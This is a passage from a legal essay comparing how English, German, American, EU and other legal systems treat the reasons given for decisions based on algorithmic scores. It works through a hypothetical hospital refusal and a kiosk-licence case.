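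English judges still apply this test. In *Ioannou v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* (2014), a planning inspector had made a witness statement about a decision he had already explained in a letter. The judge strongly discouraged this and said such a statement "should not be a backdoor second decision letter". If a court considers one, it must first work out what the original letter means without it.

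Ermakov doesn't exclude the reason in the specialist's letter, because the hospital gave it with the refusal. The rule would help the patient if she later showed that her kidneys were healthy, because the hospital could not then defend the refusal by telling the court about her lungs. It would also have difficulty relying on her heart tracing, even if its engineers had proved that the tracing lowered her score. The council in Ermakov lost even though it said that it was finally giving its true reasons.

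This encourages authorities to get the first letter right but gives them little incentive to check it afterward. If an engineer's test showed that the letter gave the wrong reason, the result would mainly help the patient's lawyers.

She could win the argument and still get no remedy. Courts in England have long been able to refuse a remedy if a new decision would clearly be the same, although Hutchison thought they should very rarely do so because of reasons that emerged during the case. Since 2015, a statute has generally required them to refuse one if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different. The hospital has already corrected her kidney result, run the system again and got 0.31. The system never used the kidney result, so a judge could correctly find both that the letter gave a false reason and that the mistake made no difference to her.

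### Germany: only the true reasons

In *Case 2*, Zußner and Wang (2026) analyse a hypothetical case under Austrian and Chinese law, and colleagues analyse it under nine other legal systems. In the case, Ms Tramp asks a local authority for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI program advises against it, and the authority refuses, saying only that a licence would be against the public interest. The contributors consider whether a court could uphold the refusal if officials gave human reasons for it at the trial.

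Cristina Fraenkel-Haeberle and Charlotte Langer, who wrote the German answer, explain that a German authority may supply missing reasons while the case is in court, which an American or English authority usually could not do. However, the German authority may give only the considerations that led to its decision, not a justification it found later. If it gave reasons for a discretionary decision at the time, it may also expand on them.

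For the kiosk case, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer conclude that officials would have to investigate why the algorithm advised against the licence and tell the court. Publishing the source code would probably not be enough, since hardly anyone could understand it. An official's own account of how Ms Tramp fell short of the legal requirements would not be enough either. If the authority could not give the algorithm's reasons because the algorithm was opaque, the court would order the authority to decide again without using that algorithm.

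Under this reading, the specialist's letter fails if the system ignored the patient's kidneys. But the hospital could still cite her heart tracing during the trial if the tracing did lower her score. German law would therefore be more lenient than English law about when a reason is given, but much stricter about whether it actually affected the system's judgment.

There are two reasons for caution. First, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer are describing a hypothetical Germany in which authorities may fully automate discretionary decisions. German law currently forbids this, and German courts have not yet had such a case. As long as a person has to make the decision, the considerations that count may be that person's own. The specialist could truthfully tell a court that he thought about the patient's kidneys before he signed, although he would have to add that he relied on the score. Second, a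 German court would uphold the refusal anyway if there were compelling legal grounds for it, whatever the algorithm had based it on.

Contributors from other legal systems gave quite different answers:

| Legal system | Whether officials could rely on reasons that they first gave in court |
|---|---|
| Austria | No, but the court would then decide the application itself and give its own reasons |
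| China | No, and the court could annul the refusal |
| EU institutions | Probably not, because people need the reasons in order to decide whether to sue |
| Italy | They could send an explanatory note, but the court could still annul the refusal, especially if the note differed from the algorithm's reasons |
| Netherlands | Partly; the court would probably annul the refusal but keep its effects, so Ms Tramp would still have no licence |
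| United Kingdom | Normally not, though a court might accept a later account of how the program had weighed the factors |
| United States | No |

The British exception, which Gordon Anthony describes, applies to a later explanation of what the program did, so it would not cover reasons from a specialist who had only read the patient's record.

### The reasons a lender must give

American credit law has dealt with scoring systems for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, applicants who are refused credit are entitled to the specific reasons. The regulation's official commentary states that these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A lender cannot meet this requirement just by saying that the applicant's score was too low.

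The commentary also does not let a lender replace the actual reason with a more sensible one. If the age of an applicant's car lowered his score, the lender must tell him so, even if he cannot see what his car has to do with repaying a loan. Hadfield's suggestion that a bank could cite any legitimate ground that fits the facts would therefore require a change in the law.

Catherine Sharkey and Caterina Barrena Hyneman, who wrote the American answer for Zußner and Wang's chapter, treated this as current law in 2026. They think similar requirements probably apply to algorithms elsewhere in government. They cite a 2022 circular in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that lenders may not use an algorithm that is too complex for them to give accurate reasons. The Bureau can withdraw a circular, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act.

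If hospitals had to follow the same rule, the letter about kidneys would break it unless the patient's kidney results were among the main things that lowered her score. It would not matter that the specialist was sincere or that his medicine was sound. A letter that gave only the score and admitted that nobody knew what had lowered it would also break the rule. The hospital would have to find out the actual factors or stop using the system.

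Even this rule leaves a choice about whom to compare the patient with. Suppose a simple system adds points for a patient's kidneys to points for her heart tracing, and the refused patient gets 10 for her kidneys and 22 for her tracing. Patients who only just pass average 20 and 35, so she is further behind them on her tracing, by 13 points against 10. Patients as a whole average 24 and 30, so she is further behind them on her kidneys, by 14 points against 8.

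The commentary lets lenders use either comparison to pick the main reasons. The hospital could name both factors if there were only two, but with forty blood values it would tell the patient about only a few, and which ones would depend on the comparison it used. If the values also interact, the hospital would need software such as SHAP to divide the score among them, and Babic and Cohen's objections to such software would apply.

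### European rights to an explanation

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to information about how others use their data. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved in certain automated decisions about them.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The judges held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually used to get that result from the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, but saying how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which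 then decides how much the customer may see.

The specialist's reason, "poor kidney function", would not meet this standard, because the specialist doesn't know what procedure the system used. The engineer's test would come much closer if the engineer also varied the patient's heart tracing. The engineer could then say, "Healthy kidney results would leave your estimate at 31 in 100, but a clean heart tracing would raise it to 52", which is the kind of variation the judges had in mind.

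The hospital might reply that this right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, and that a specialist signed the letter. The Court of Justice had already weakened that reply in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A specialist who never departs from the cut-off would therefore struggle to show that the decision was his. He would have a better argument if he sometimes overruled the system, but his patients might then lose the right to an explanation.

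Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends to decisions that people make with the help of AI. If such a decision significantly harms someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the Article applies only to systems on a list of high-risk uses. Leonardo Parona, who wrote the EU answer in the kiosk case, doubts that the kiosk program is on the list. The refused patient has a better chance of being covered, since the list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for healthcare. A system that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device would not be covered.

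When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, including the rule that defines them, on which Article 86 depends. A patient who wants to rely on Article 86 should first check the timetable in force.

The specialist's letter would probably fail under Article 86 because it does not mention the system. He might fix that with one sentence saying that the system scored the patient at 0.31 and that the hospital refuses everyone below 0.40. This would explain the system's role in the decision, but not what lowered her score. Courts have yet to settle whether the Article requires more. If they decide it does not, the hospital could keep citing her kidneys as one of the main elements of the decision.

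### What the specialist can swear to

Suppose the system produces the score at 9:00. At 9:10, the specialist finds the poor kidney results, decides they justify the refusal, and cites them in the letter, which he signs at 9:15. If the patient sues, he can truthfully swear that he had her kidney results in mind when he refused her.

A court that follows Chenery or Ermakov would have no ground for calling this reason late. When a human official makes the whole decision, the reason he gives at the time is reasonably good evidence of what moved him, though experiments on choice blindness show that it is far from perfect. Judges could therefore use timing as a rough test of whether a reason was genuine. But the hospital's specialist can pass that test without knowing anything about how the system produced the score. The problem is worse because people tend to follow a machine's advice, so he may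 come to believe that he would have refused her anyway.

Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer would close this gap by treating the algorithm's reasons as the authority's own. A self-learning system would then be lawful only if officials could examine the main factors behind each decision. French law already has a similar requirement. According to Maximilien Lanna, the French Constitutional Council has ruled that whoever uses an algorithm to make decisions about people must control it well enough to explain to them, intelligibly and in detail, how it worked in their case. On request, a French authority must also disclose how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used, and how it weighted them for that person.

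Either rule would exclude the specialist's letter. But it would probably also rule out a system that nobody can explain, and patients who would have recovered because of that system's better predictions would not recover.

Eidelson's test for pretext would be easier to meet if courts applied it to hospitals. The specialist would have to give every reason without which he would have decided differently, including the score, but he would not have to know what caused the score. The patient would then learn that the condition of her kidneys had not decided the matter by itself, and she could challenge the data and the system in her appeal.

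Dutch law would help her check the data. Louise Verboeket and Jacobine van den Brink explain that a Dutch authority must disclose, without being asked, the data and assumptions specific to a decision, so that the person affected can challenge their accuracy. A Dutch refusal letter would therefore have to list the heart tracing among the results the hospital entered. The patient might then discover the loose electrode, even if the specialist had never thought of it.

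Courts could also set an earlier cutoff and treat a reason as late if the official found it after seeing the system's output. The specialist's reason would then be acceptable only if he had recorded it before nine o'clock. His note would still not explain the score, but he could no longer satisfy the rule by finding a reason in the record after seeing the low score.

All the rules that require the system's actual reasons work only if someone can inspect the system. Sharkey and Hyneman expect that if a private company had built the kiosk program, American trade-secret law would probably have kept Ms Tramp from learning how it worked. In *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case they cite, a Wisconsin defendant learned nothing about the algorithm that had assessed him. But Italy's highest administrative court held in 2019 that a company that supplies such tools to a public authority accepts the transparency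 that goes with public power, so its claim to confidentiality is irrelevant. A hospital in any country could require the same transparency in its purchase contract.
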